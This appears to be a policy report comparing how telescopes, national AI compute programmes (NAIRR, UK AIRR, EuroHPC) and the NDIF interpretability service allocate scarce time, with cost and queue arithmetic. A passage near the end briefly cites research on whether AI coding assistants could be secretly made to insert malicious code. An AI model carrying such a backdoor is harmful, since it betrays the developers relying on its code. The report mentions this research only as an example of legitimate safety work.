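During that year, nobody outside the team can see the data. STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* also bars other teams from repeating the observation without a good scientific reason. This rule is meant to save telescope time, but it also strengthens the first team's near-monopoly.

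Treasury programmes, which are designed to be useful to many other astronomers, have no exclusive period by default, and neither do Large or calibration programmes. Their teams can request one, but the committee may refuse it and still approve the observations. Other teams can choose six months, three months or no exclusive period instead of a year.

Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that 2,275 hours of observations in Webb's Cycle 5, or 28% of the total, have no exclusive period. Large programmes received only 1,430 hours, so at least 845 of the open hours belong to smaller programmes. Some of these are presumably Treasury or calibration programmes, and in others the team gave up its exclusive rights. Teams may do this to improve their chances of winning time, as some Hubble applicants did.

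### What astronomers do with archived data

Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, counted papers based on data from STScI's archive, which holds observations from more than 20 missions. They call a paper archival if none of its authors belonged to the team that proposed the observations. Archival papers using Hubble data outnumbered the original teams' papers within a decade of launch and now appear at more than three times the rate. About a third of Webb papers already involve outsiders' use of data, although the telescope began scientific work only in July 2022 and most teams get a year of exclusive access to their data.

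The archive also partly protects an observatory against teams that never publish. About 88% of Hubble's programmes up to Cycle 29 have produced at least one paper. When the first paper took more than five years to appear, researchers outside the original team had usually written it or contributed to it.

The median Hubble Treasury programme has contributed to 80 papers, compared with 15 for the median Large programme and 3 for the median Very Small one. CANDELS, a Treasury survey of distant galaxies, accounts for roughly 8% of all citations to Hubble papers. But Very Small programmes did best relative to the telescope time they used.

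| Hubble programme type | Median papers per programme | Median papers per orbit of telescope time |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 80 | 0.44 |
| Large | 15 | 0.13 |
| Very Small | 3 | 0.67 |

Comparing Treasury with Large programmes is more useful for understanding data sharing, because both usually take a lot of observing time. Treasury programmes produced over three times as many papers per orbit. Their teams often received money to turn raw observations into combined images and other products that anyone could use, which suggests that careful preparation matters as well as early release. But the Treasury figure is inflated, because Shaw and colleagues moved a few famous early surveys into that category, including the Hubble Deep Field, and those surveys might have attracted many papers under any rules.

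Most archived data are open to anyone, without an application or an account. Archival researchers compete for money instead, and their odds are not much better than observers'. In Cycle 5, STScI accepted 13 of 107 ordinary archival proposals (12%), compared with 9% of observing proposals.

In return, the archive asks users to acknowledge the source of the data, but even this small duty is hard to enforce. Some authors leave the acknowledgement out, so Shaw and colleagues could not rely on acknowledgements to find papers that used the data. STScI staff have to search the text and read how each author used the data.

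### Does a deadline make teams publish faster?

An exclusive period that ends on a fixed date might push a team to publish before its rivals can see the data. Researchers can test this with Hubble, because STScI cut the maximum period from 12 months to six starting with Cycle 25, which began in 2017.

The rule change had no clear effect on how quickly astronomers published. In Hubble's early years, half of all programmes had produced a paper within about 2.1 years of their last observation. For Cycles 25 to 29 that time was about 1.6 years, but it had been falling slowly for decades, and Shaw and colleagues could not see an extra drop when the rule changed. The *WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report*, a planning study for what became NASA's Roman Space Telescope, likewise found no strong link between the length of exclusive periods and how promptly astronomers published.

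Half of the recent Hubble programmes had still not produced a paper about a year after the exclusive period ended. This weakens the claim that teams need exclusivity to finish their work, since most finish without it. It equally weakens the hope that a shorter period will make them finish sooner.

Neither result shows how often another group published a team's main idea first, which is what astronomers fear most. Measuring this would require comparing how often outsiders beat teams to publication before and after the change, with large and small teams counted separately. The average could stay the same even if other groups published a few students' thesis results first.

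### The dispute over ending the exclusive period

In August 2022 the White House told federal agencies to make publicly funded research freely available. According to Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* (2023), NASA then considered ending exclusive access to Webb data, and wanted to cut the exclusive period to six months as a first step. An astronomer objected in Scientific American that this went much further than the White House had asked.

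Opponents argued that small teams would suffer most. Gerard Williger of the University of Louisville, whose graduate student also worked as a teaching assistant, told Physics Today that even six months might be too short if his data arrived at the start of the autumn term (*NASA science moves toward greater sharing of data and software*). Mark McCaughrean of the European Space Agency similarly feared that large, wealthy groups would finish the analysis before a lecturer with a heavy teaching load could begin in the summer (Photonics Online, 2023).

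*Getting Ready for LISA* (2020), which discusses a planned gravitational-wave observatory in space, also points out that a closed period gives a team time to check its results and catch false detections before others waste effort on them. This matters most early in a mission, when nobody fully understands the instrument.

But many more astronomers have no data to protect, and some of them are in small groups too. Webb's Cycle 5 proposals involved 7,363 people, but only 2,333 are on the accepted ones. The other 5,000 or so would gain from seeing the observations sooner, as would astronomers who never applied. Chris Lintott, an astronomer at Oxford, told Physics Today that the benefits of sharing outweigh the dangers. Others noted that the winning team has a head start anyway, because it has been thinking about the problem since before it applied.

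Jackie Faherty of the American Museum of Natural History told an interviewer that she was entirely in favour of equal access to data from a public telescope (Michigan Public, 2023). But when she worked on some of Webb's first open data, she kept wondering whether somebody else was doing the same analysis. She found that this pressure was worst for early-career scientists, who were slower at the work and had more to lose, and suggested letting teams request a short exclusive period as an exception (WNYC's *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views from Hubble*).

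Much of the dispute is about credit, which genomics addresses without withholding data. Producers publish a marker paper that puts their plans on record and lets them collect citations while others use the data. Physics Today reports a similar suggestion for astronomy, to publish winning proposals so that later papers can cite them. STScI currently publishes the abstracts and observing details of accepted proposals but keeps the main text confidential. Citations would be less help to a student whose thesis depends on being first.

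NASA has not abolished the exclusive-access period. *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* explains that doing so would require NASA to renegotiate its agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies, which specify one year. After surveying astronomers, STScI announced in its Cycle 4 rules that it was discussing a shorter period, but not zero. In Cycle 6, Very Small, Small and Medium programmes still get 12 months by default, while the teams with the most telescope time must justify any exclusivity. This fits the argument about small teams fairly well, although a small programme can belong to a large and wealthy group.

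## Which facility rules suit public AI compute programmes?

A public programme that gives away GPU-hours is closer to a telescope or a supercomputing centre than to a genome database, because hours used by one team are unavailable to others and unused hours cannot be saved for later. But it differs from a telescope in two ways that affect nearly every rule. Researchers with money can rent GPUs from a company, and how much useful AI work a given sum buys changes within months.

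### How NAIRR decides

NAIRR accepts research requests all year round. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe what happens to them.

1. The applicant writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing and storage required, the support needed and the team.
2. At least two reviewers read the request, and more may read a large or complicated one. Reviews take place about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
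3. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources matches the successful requests to machines or services. It may change the amount or the machine.
4. The programme notifies the winners within three months.
5. The supplier sets up the team's access, which takes another one to three weeks.
6. The team finishes using its award within 12 months and reports on its progress.

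Unlike a telescope, NAIRR has a step that matches teams to machines. It draws on many machines with different owners, so a team that asks for one cluster may be assigned to another. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that the companies on the committee not see their applications.

The project must involve AI, its results must be open, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* adds that teams should make their products public "to the extent possible", send brief updates after one month and six months, and write a three-page final report.

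NAIRR reviewers consider whether the project fits current priorities, whether the team is ready and experienced, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR, and whether the amount requested is justified. Scientific importance is not a separate criterion, although applicants must show that their method has merit. At INCITE and the Advanced Photon Source, by contrast, scientific impact is the most important criterion.

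NAIRR also has a much lighter route, the start-up request, which covers one resource for up to three months. Applicants fill in an online form, can attach one page, and receive a decision within two weeks. Teams use these awards to test their code and measure what a full project would need, much as newcomers to DOE's largest machines use discretionary time.

Decisions through the NAIRR Pilot's main application route seem to have slowed. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (May 2024) said that a request submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of that month. The pilot's FAQ later gave the end of the following month as typical, and the guidance now allows up to three months. Part of the change may reflect caution, since the three-month figure is a limit and the earlier ones were targets.

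### Checking the arithmetic

Applicants often struggle to estimate how much computing they need. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) reproduces several requests to show what reviewers look for.

In one faulty request, the applicants ask for 18,000 node-hours, with four GPUs per node, on Lonestar6, a supercomputer in Texas. That is 72,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of what the 48 A100 processors listed for Lonestar6 could supply in a year. The experiments they cite as evidence add up to 5,600 GPU-hours at most. They may have planned a dozen similar experiments, but they don't say so.

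Another request, which Michael and Middelkoop label excellent, bases its estimate on a measured training run, which took about 500 hours on an A100. The team plans 200 runs and requests 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine, plus 25,000 hours on a second machine with a different kind of processor. Since 200 runs would take 100,000 hours on A100s, the requested time is enough if each machine does half the runs and the second is twice as fast. The applicants give that speed-up for a newer Nvidia chip, the H100, but not for the second machine, so reviewers have to infer part of the calculation even in this request.

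A third example, also labelled excellent, contains a mistake. A team that runs a public data portal wants to add tools based on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. It asks for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million, and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge.) The monthly cost is

50 × $5 + 75 × $15 = $250 + $1,125 = $1,375.

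The request gives $1,335, and therefore asks for about $16,000 for the year when it needs $16,500.

The $40 error hardly matters, but the token estimate might. The portal has around a million users a month, each making several queries, so 50 million input tokens works out to only 50 per user, or roughly 40 words for all of a person's queries. Unless most users ignore the new tools, the actual bill could be many times higher. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would miss this.

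### How much NAIRR has awarded, and how much it has

The National AI Research Resource gave 35 projects access in its first round, in May 2024. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) reports that the programme had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. At most 58% of requests had therefore been approved, though some of the others may still have been under review. Bruch puts the total after two and a half years at about 900 research teams and educators.

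NAIRR's approval rate is far above Webb's one in 11, but it is a poor measure of scarcity because the matching committee can approve a project and award less than the applicants requested. There seems to be no official total of hours requested and awarded, so outsiders can't calculate NAIRR's oversubscription.

Capacity is also hard to estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot's first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But Summit, a DOE supercomputer due to retire that October, accounted for 87.5% of that. Without Summit, the estimate falls to around 600 H100s. The pilot could also use the machines for only part of the time.

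NSF has since paid for newer hardware. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues list contain 1,360 H100-generation GPUs, along with many older ones. Other programmes use some of these machines too, so the GPU-hours supplied to NAIRR projects are a more useful measure. Johnson writes in *Investing in the Future of Research* that two related systems in Illinois, Delta and DeltaAI, supply these projects with 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year, or about 300 A100s running all the time.

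Adding hardware may not shorten the line of applicants by much. Canada's unusually full figures for its national competition show demand for GPUs growing with supply (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). The figures measure GPU capacity in a unit that adjusts for differences in chip speed.

| Canada's competition | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU capacity | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
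| Share of requested GPU time awarded | 21% | 31% |
| Share of requested ordinary processor time awarded | 43% | 84% |

Capacity roughly tripled for both CPUs and GPUs. CPU requests rose by only about 10%, so most CPU users got nearly what they asked for, while GPU requests nearly doubled. Some of the extra GPU demand must have come from applicants who needed the time but had previously thought it hopeless to ask. The Alliance also reports that in most cases applicants request more GPU time than they need and then underuse it, so part of the increase was padding or poor estimation.

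### What the $35 million buys

NSF's new operations centre should make NAIRR easier to use, but it won't add computing capacity for research. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner. The centre will run a single national portal, coordinate the suppliers, train and support users, and gradually take over work that separate teams did during the pilot. It must also convene a user forum with an elected chair and board.

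Under NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre can't use the money to buy or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects, to carry out research itself, or to hold competitions that select and fund new resources for NAIRR. The computing still has to come from machines that agencies fund separately and from companies' contributions. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months.

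The $35 million comes to $7 million a year over five years. If NAIRR keeps adding teams and educators at the pilot's average rate of about 360 a year, that is roughly $19,000 for each, enough to rent about 9,700 GPU-hours at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. This slightly overstates the cost of coordination for each team or educator, because the centre will also organise data and training for people who never apply for time. Even so, coordinating many suppliers is a large part of what such a programme costs.

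### British and European alternatives

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has a simpler structure because it offers time on only two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, four times as many as the federally supported machines on NAIRR's list have. Zenith in Cambridge replaced an older AIRR system, Dawn, in October 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, manages access to both machines.

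EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had chosen 19 AI Factories by October 2025. These combine supercomputers with staff who help people use them. The table compares some British access routes with EuroHPC's three routes for companies, using the terms that applied when EuroHPC opened them in 2025.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Speed | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | About a month from application to access | Researchers at universities, companies and other UK organisations |
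| UK AI Open Access, 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | At least 38 days from the deadline to the start | UK researchers and AI developers working in priority fields |
| EU Playground | Small trials | Days | Mainly small companies and start-ups |
| EU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | Days | Companies that already know how to use supercomputers |
| EU Large Scale | Over 50,000 | Longer, with expert review after periodic deadlines | Companies with large AI projects |

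EuroHPC has separate calls for scientists. The UK also has a Rapid Access route that gives small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 GPU-hours for three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

Gateway has the lightest review of the British routes described here. One member of the delivery team assesses each request, and the programme makes awards every fortnight (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Staff sort requests into three tiers and give time to the top tier first, with newcomers to AIRR ahead of others. They draw lots when there isn't enough time for everyone in that tier, and can draw lots in the middle tier if any time is left.

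The larger call adds distributed peer review, which ALMA also uses. *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Each applicant had to review up to five other proposals or lose their own, and a partial lottery then decided close cases. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that the scores they give can't affect the ranking of their own proposals, which removes the incentive to mark down a rival.

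AIRR has adopted two reforms that many older facilities are still debating. But each proposal gets five reviews, half as many as at ALMA, so individual reviewers' mistakes will matter more. No one seems to have published a comparison of the projects that won the lottery with those that lost it. Such a comparison would take little effort and be unusually informative, because only chance separates winners from losers within the lottery group.

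Gateway's lack of a limit on applications per researcher looks like a mistake. A researcher may submit any number as long as each stands alone, so someone with five plausible projects has five chances in the draw. An earlier mid-sized route, Innovator, allowed each person to lead only one application (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*).

AIRR also sets stricter terms for companies than for universities. A small company doing industrial research can receive compute worth up to 70% of the project's eligible costs and must pay the rest. For work closer to a product, the limit is 45%. DOE's terms depend on whether users intend to publish, while the UK's depend on the size of the company and how close the work is to market.

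### Vouchers or machine time?

Researchers who lose a competition for GPU-hours can quickly rent the same chips commercially, whereas astronomers who are refused time on the James Webb Space Telescope cannot buy time on an equivalent. A government could therefore give researchers money for computing and let them choose a supplier. DOE's definition of a user facility seems to favour this approach because it excludes capabilities that the private sector already offers.

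Vouchers let a team start at once, pick suitable hardware and leave a supplier whose service is bad. They also cover things no public machine can offer, such as access to a company's closed model. And the government doesn't have to guess years ahead which chips researchers will want.

Cash also discourages waste. A team with free GPU-hours, or with credits that buy only computing, has little reason to use less. A team that could put its savings towards a student's salary would think harder before starting a 40th training run. Canada reports over-requesting, and cash would address this better than asking applicants to estimate more carefully.

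The case for machine time rests mostly on price. A public centre buys in bulk and makes no profit, but it pays for idle hours as well as busy ones. If *k* is the cost of supplying one GPU-hour of capacity, *u* is the fraction of those hours that researchers use, and *p* is the rental price, owning is cheaper when

*k* / *u* < *p*.

If a public machine costs $1 per hour of capacity and renting costs $2 an hour, the public machine is cheaper as long as researchers use more than half of its hours. Well-run centres reserve far more than half of their hours for jobs. Many of those jobs use their GPUs poorly, but they would do so on rented machines too.

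Public centres also employ people who help scientists get their code running, and they can build secure systems for sensitive data. Free hours are simpler to administer than cash, from which US universities often take a share for overheads. The common objection that vouchers push up the price of scarce chips is weak at this scale. About 114 GPUs running all year provide a million GPU-hours, while CSET noted that Meta alone planned to have over 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

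NAIRR already combines the two designs. According to NSF, Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its cloud, Nvidia offered $24 million of computing on its own cloud, and another partner pledged a million GPU-hours. These credits are less useful than a true voucher because each works with only one supplier. They also depend on the donors, and by January 2026 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all paused. The UK added a "cloud access call" to its programme in July 2026 (*AI Research Resource*, 2026), presumably to supplement its own machines with rented ones.

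Vouchers that work with any supplier seem best for small projects, access to commercial models and teams that need unusual hardware. Public machines seem best where demand is steady enough to keep them busy. Cash is attractive in theory, but a programme that gave it out would be an ordinary research funder, and its reviewers would have to assess salaries and equipment as well as computing.

### What a three-month wait costs

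Astronomers can usually wait a few months because most galaxies change little in a year. AI changes much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate holds, the cost after *t* years is 13^(−*t*) of today's.

| Wait | What a $1,000 result would then cost |
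|---|---|
| Two weeks | $906 |
| One month | $808 |
| Three months | $527 |
| One year | $77 |

This does not mean that a three-month review destroys half the value of an award. A team with a fixed budget of credits could do nearly twice as much after the wait, so falling prices are, taken alone, a reason to be patient. (A team with a fixed number of GPU-hours gains less, because part of the fall comes from better chips, and its machine stays the same.)

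A study of how a particular model behaves loses much of its interest if people move on to the next model while the team waits for compute. Companies and rich universities don't have to wait, so they can publish first. The cost estimate in the application also goes out of date. If the data portal's costs fell at Epoch AI's rate throughout the year, its $16,500 of work would cost about $5,900, provided the team kept switching to the cheapest model that did the job equally well.

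A programme can deal with the last problem by releasing credits in instalments, as ACCESS does. To deal with the others it has to decide faster, and a simple calculation shows how much delay is tolerable. If careful review makes the chosen projects more valuable by a fraction *g*, and the delay costs them a fraction *d* of their value, review is worthwhile only if

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) > 1,

even if the reviewers work for nothing. With *g* at 10%, the delay may cost at most 9%. If a project's value fell as fast as Epoch AI's costs, that limit would arrive in two weeks. Most research keeps its value much better than that, and a new method or dataset may be useful for years. But for a test of a newly released model, two weeks may be about right.

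Most of the delay comes from waiting for the monthly batch, matching projects to machines and setting up accounts. Review adds little, since two people can each read three pages in about an hour. The UK's larger call allowed 38 days between its deadline and the first possible start, though its awards were far bigger. However, someone who has an idea the day after a deadline must wait for the next call, whereas NAIRR is always open. One of Antypas's lessons from NAIRR's first year is that access may need to become faster and more interactive.

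### Large runs and small experiments

Training a large model from scratch takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together for weeks. Jobs of that size wait longest in a shared queue, so they need a dedicated block of GPUs for a fixed period, which makes them more like telescope observations than ordinary computing jobs.

Training a single large model can consume a whole programme's computing. CSET calculated in 2024 that all the computing NAIRR had assigned to projects on specific machines was enough to train one model like GPT-3.5 but not one like GPT-4. Antypas suggests that researchers working at the largest scales may have to form consortia, as particle physicists do.

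Most AI safety experiments are far smaller, because they study or modify a model that already exists. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, used NAIRR to investigate whether someone could secretly make AI coding assistants insert malicious code (NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*). This work usually involves many short runs on a few GPUs, with pauses to look at the results, and it suits an ordinary queue or a small voucher. The exceptions are studies of training itself, such as tests of whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. Researchers can often start those on small models, but may eventually need a block.

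### Which rules to copy

Light review for small requests transfers best, and the speed of AI strengthens the case for it. In Canada, any researcher with an account can run jobs without applying, but at lower priority than teams that won an award. To compete for an award, a team must request GPU time that costs the Digital Research Alliance of Canada at least about C$29,000 to provide. The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity in 2025, which left room for smaller users. A programme with spare capacity should probably admit small users without review.

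Expert panels for large requests also suit public AI compute programmes, because one award at the UK's maximum uses as many hours as 140 Gateway projects. For awards of that size, NAIRR should judge scientific importance explicitly and, like INCITE, require a performance test. The UK's Innovator route used a weaker test, releasing a newcomer's full award only after a trial month. UKRI's example of success was a project using at least 10,000 GPU-hours, but a badly written program can use up hours as easily as a good one.

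Public AI compute programmes can adopt expiry rules for machine time with little change, except that AI awards should be shorter. NERSC's records show why a programme has to start checking usage early. On 1 April 2024, a quarter of the way through the year, only 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their award, while another 7% had already used that much. NAIRR's 12-month limit alone would leave the slow projects' hours idle for most of a year. A longer deadline does less harm for credits, because an unspent dollar isn't lost the way an unused hour is. The deadline on credits mainly stops teams from holding money that others could use.

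Top-ups work well alongside expiry. A Gateway project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. Applicants who know this have less reason to pad their first request.

Score ageing helps proposals that narrowly miss selection at the Advanced Photon Source, but it suits AI compute programmes poorly. It can take eight months to work, and by then an AI team might want a different model, a different chip and half as many hours. Gateway does not carry unsuccessful applications forward, which seems right if reapplying takes an afternoon, since rejected teams should revise their estimates anyway.

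Partial lotteries suit mid-sized requests because they speed up decisions, and speed matters more in AI than in astronomy. But the draw needs some control on request size as well as a limit on entries per person. A single winning request for 1.4 million hours would take more than a sixth of the UK's 8 million. Separate draws for large and small requests would fix this.

Data-sharing rules suit public AI compute programmes in principle, but NAIRR's version is vague. Its teams must share their results openly, yet the published expectations set no date for releasing code, data or models. NAIRR could copy the human genome project's funders and consider a team's record of sharing before giving it another award. A deadline six months after the project ends would leave time to write a paper. The rule needs an exception for hazardous results. A team that deliberately trains a model to write malicious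 code should publish its methods and findings, but it might reasonably offer the model only under controlled access.

### An illustration with one million GPU-hours

The following division is an illustration and not any programme's actual policy. It assumes a public cluster that supplies one million GPU-hours a year.

| Use | GPU-hours | Awards | Who decides | Time to decide | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
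| Start-up | 150,000 | 300 of 500 hours | One staff member | One week | 3 months |
| Standard | 400,000 | 80 of 5,000 hours | Two reviewers, with a lottery for close cases | One month | 6 months |
| Large | 300,000 | 4 of 75,000 hours | A panel, after a performance test | Two months | 12 months |
| Urgent | 50,000 | 10 of 5,000 hours | The director | Three days | 1 month |
| Open queue | 100,000 | None | The scheduler, using fair-share | No decision needed | Does not apply |

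A start-up award would cover one training run like those in the 50,000-hour request, and a standard award would cover ten. The urgent share is for questions that can't wait, such as how a model released that week behaves. The open queue takes hours that expire elsewhere and gives small users some compute time while they wait for a decision.

Matching the depth of review to the size of the request saves a lot of work. Suppose a programme receives 400 start-up requests that take 20 minutes each to check, 240 standard requests that each take two reviewers two hours, and 16 large ones that each take five panellists six hours. Reviewing them all would take about 1,570 hours. If all 656 requests went through the full panel review, it would take nearly 19,700 hours.

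The large awards are the hardest to fit in. A cluster of this size has about 114 GPUs, and a team that reserved 64 of them would need 49 days to use 75,000 GPU-hours. Four such teams, one after another, would leave everyone else with 50 GPUs for more than half the year. That is tolerable if most other jobs are small. But a single award at the UK's upper limit of 1.4 million GPU-hours would exceed the whole pool, so a programme this small would have to rent GPUs elsewhere or send the team to a larger machine.

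## How should a service that opens up model internals share its capacity?

NAIRR gives a team GPU-hours and lets the team decide how to use them. NDIF instead keeps models loaded and runs small pieces of researchers' code inside them, so it needs rules about which models stay in memory as well as whose experiment runs next.

### How an experiment reaches the model

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free library from the NDIF team that extends PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. To explain the system, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the experiment that made Llama 3.1 continue with "lie" instead of "truth". It takes about a dozen lines of code.

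1. The researcher names the model and the prompt. NNsight downloads a description of the model's structure but not its weights, so a laptop is enough.
2. Inside a marked block of code, the researcher picks three neurons (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) in layer 16, sets their activations at the end of the prompt to 10, and asks to save the model's output. Nothing runs yet.
3. When the block ends, NNsight converts it into an intervention graph. This is a list of operations, with links that show where each one reads from the model or writes to it.
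4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for that model.
5. The server runs the model on the prompt. At layer 16 it overwrites the three activations, and the rest of the model continues from the changed values.
6. The researcher's computer downloads the values marked for saving. Everything else stays on the server.

A graph can't contain a loop. An experiment can read a value in layer 5 and use it to change layer 10 in the same pass. Using a value from layer 10 to change layer 5 takes a second pass, because layer 5 has already run. NNsight lets researchers bundle many passes into one request, called a session. One of the paper's examples trains a probe (a small model that predicts something from activations) for 50 rounds in a single session. Two requests can therefore occupy the server for very different lengths of time.

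### Why users can share one copy

Groups on an ordinary cluster can run any program, so if two groups shared one copy of a model, a careless line of code from either could change the weights for both. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that Anthropic's internal research tool, Garçon, also lets researchers insert arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

NDIF can offer co-tenancy, meaning that several users' experiments run safely on one loaded copy of a model, because it restricts what a graph may do. Users can't change the weights directly, and the server accepts only operations on an approved list. To test a different weight, a user can change that weight's effect on the calculation without changing the stored value.

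The paper describes these protections but doesn't report any attempt to break them. The protections also don't stop the shared copy from failing. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which 16 European researchers used NDIF's software on a server in Ansbach, Germany. Models split across several GPUs occasionally crashed, and when a shared model crashes, it interrupts everyone using it.

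Time limits on computing clusters are another obstacle. Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on a university supercomputer and found that time-limited sessions did not suit a service that has to run continuously.

The version of the server that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested runs one user's request at a time, although the team plans to combine several users' prompts in one pass. In a load test with up to 100 simulated users sending short prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. Sharing a loaded model therefore saved memory and loading time in that version, but not computing time.

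### The 2024 survey and benchmarks

To help argue for NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field, kept the 184 papers that experimented on open-weight models, and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%.

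In 2024 the median open-weight model released had 10.3 times as many parameters as the median model studied, compared with 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. The ratio did not rise steadily, ranging from 4.8 to 67.7 in the years between. The paper suggests that hardware and engineering barriers explain part of the gap. That is plausible, but researchers also choose small models because experiments on them are quick and easy to compare with earlier work, and the survey can't separate these reasons.

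The benchmarks tested activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. The team ran it on Meta's older OPT models with a batch of 32 sentences, both on a dedicated cluster machine and on NDIF. Every test used a sample size of 128. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Parameters | Dedicated machine: load + run | NDIF: set up + run |
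|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.85 + 0.04 = 0.89 | 0.30 + 0.59 = 0.89 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 + 0.07 = 1.31 | 0.41 + 0.63 = 1.04 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 + 0.26 = 3.73 | 0.32 + 0.55 = 0.87 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 + 1.89 = 25.59 | 0.42 + 2.74 = 3.16 |

According to the paper's text, remote use was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. By its own figures, remote use became faster at a smaller size, between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

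The whole advantage comes from not having to load the model. The experiment itself took longer on NDIF at every size, so a dedicated machine wins if the researcher loads the model once and runs enough experiments. The break-even number is

(loading time saved) / (extra time per run).

For the 66-billion-parameter model, that is 23.3 / 0.85, or about 27 runs. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took longer to load, it is about 114. These figures leave out the wait for a cluster job to start, which at Princeton had a median of two days for multi-GPU jobs. They also leave out the time that a user with dedicated GPUs keeps them reserved while reading results and deciding what to try next. NDIF is therefore probably better for occasional experiments than the benchmark suggests.

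A second benchmark compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers across many people's computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send intermediate values to the user's computer and back, while NDIF changes them on the server.

There is little newer evidence on use. NDIF counts 32 papers that used the service. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports over 110 papers that used either the service or NNsight, so the researchers behind most of them presumably ran NNsight on their own machines. NDIF does not seem to have published how many people use it each week, how long they wait or how busy its GPUs are.

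The German pilot gives some idea of the load on a small service. It attracted 29 applicants and received just over 700 requests on its busiest day. If each request took five seconds, that day's work would have fitted into an hour.

### Memory can run out before computing time

The German server was nevertheless full. It had eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Five held a 70-billion-parameter model, two held an 8-billion-parameter one, and the last held GPT-2 small, whose 124 million parameters take up about 0.25 GB at two bytes each. The software could not put a second model on the same GPU, so nearly all of the last GPU's memory was unavailable to anyone else.

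NDIF has the same problem with much larger models. In June 2026 it was using one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The largest Llama 3.1 needs

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the eight together have 1,128 GB. Llama fits, with 318 GB left over for activations, gradients and the values that users save. But NDIF also offers DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would need 1,342 GB, more than the machine has. At one byte, it would need 671 GB, which fits, but not alongside Llama.

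Storing both models at one byte per parameter would reduce the total to 1,076 GB. That would leave very little room to run experiments, and rounding the weights might change the internals that researchers want to study.

For the largest models, the scarce resource is a model slot, meaning enough memory to keep one model loaded. NDIF lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas as "hot" and its two largest models as "warm", which probably means those two are loaded one at a time.

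Taking turns has a cost. The 70-billion-parameter Llama took 44 seconds to load in the benchmarks, so one with 405 billion would take about four minutes at the same rate. A similar service at Argonne National Laboratory warns of 10 to 15 minutes. If a model takes *L* minutes to load and then stays for *R* minutes, the fraction of time lost is

*L* / (*L* + *R*).

If loading a model takes ten minutes, the machine loses 25% of its time when each model runs for half an hour between loads, 8% when each runs for two hours, and under 1% when each runs for a day. However, longer runs make the other model's users wait longer.

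### Present access at NDIF and Argonne

Eligible researchers can use NDIF without submitting a proposal. They register for a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started*, which mentions no request limits or queue rules. People who don't write code can use NDIF's browser-based tool, Workbench. Users can also have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints saved partway through training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

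Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NDIF tracks each person's usage to keep access fair, but they don't say how. It is also unclear how long an on-demand model stays loaded, or how NDIF decides which models are always available. An external board advises NDIF on strategy and the community's needs, but NDIF has no published procedure for choosing models.

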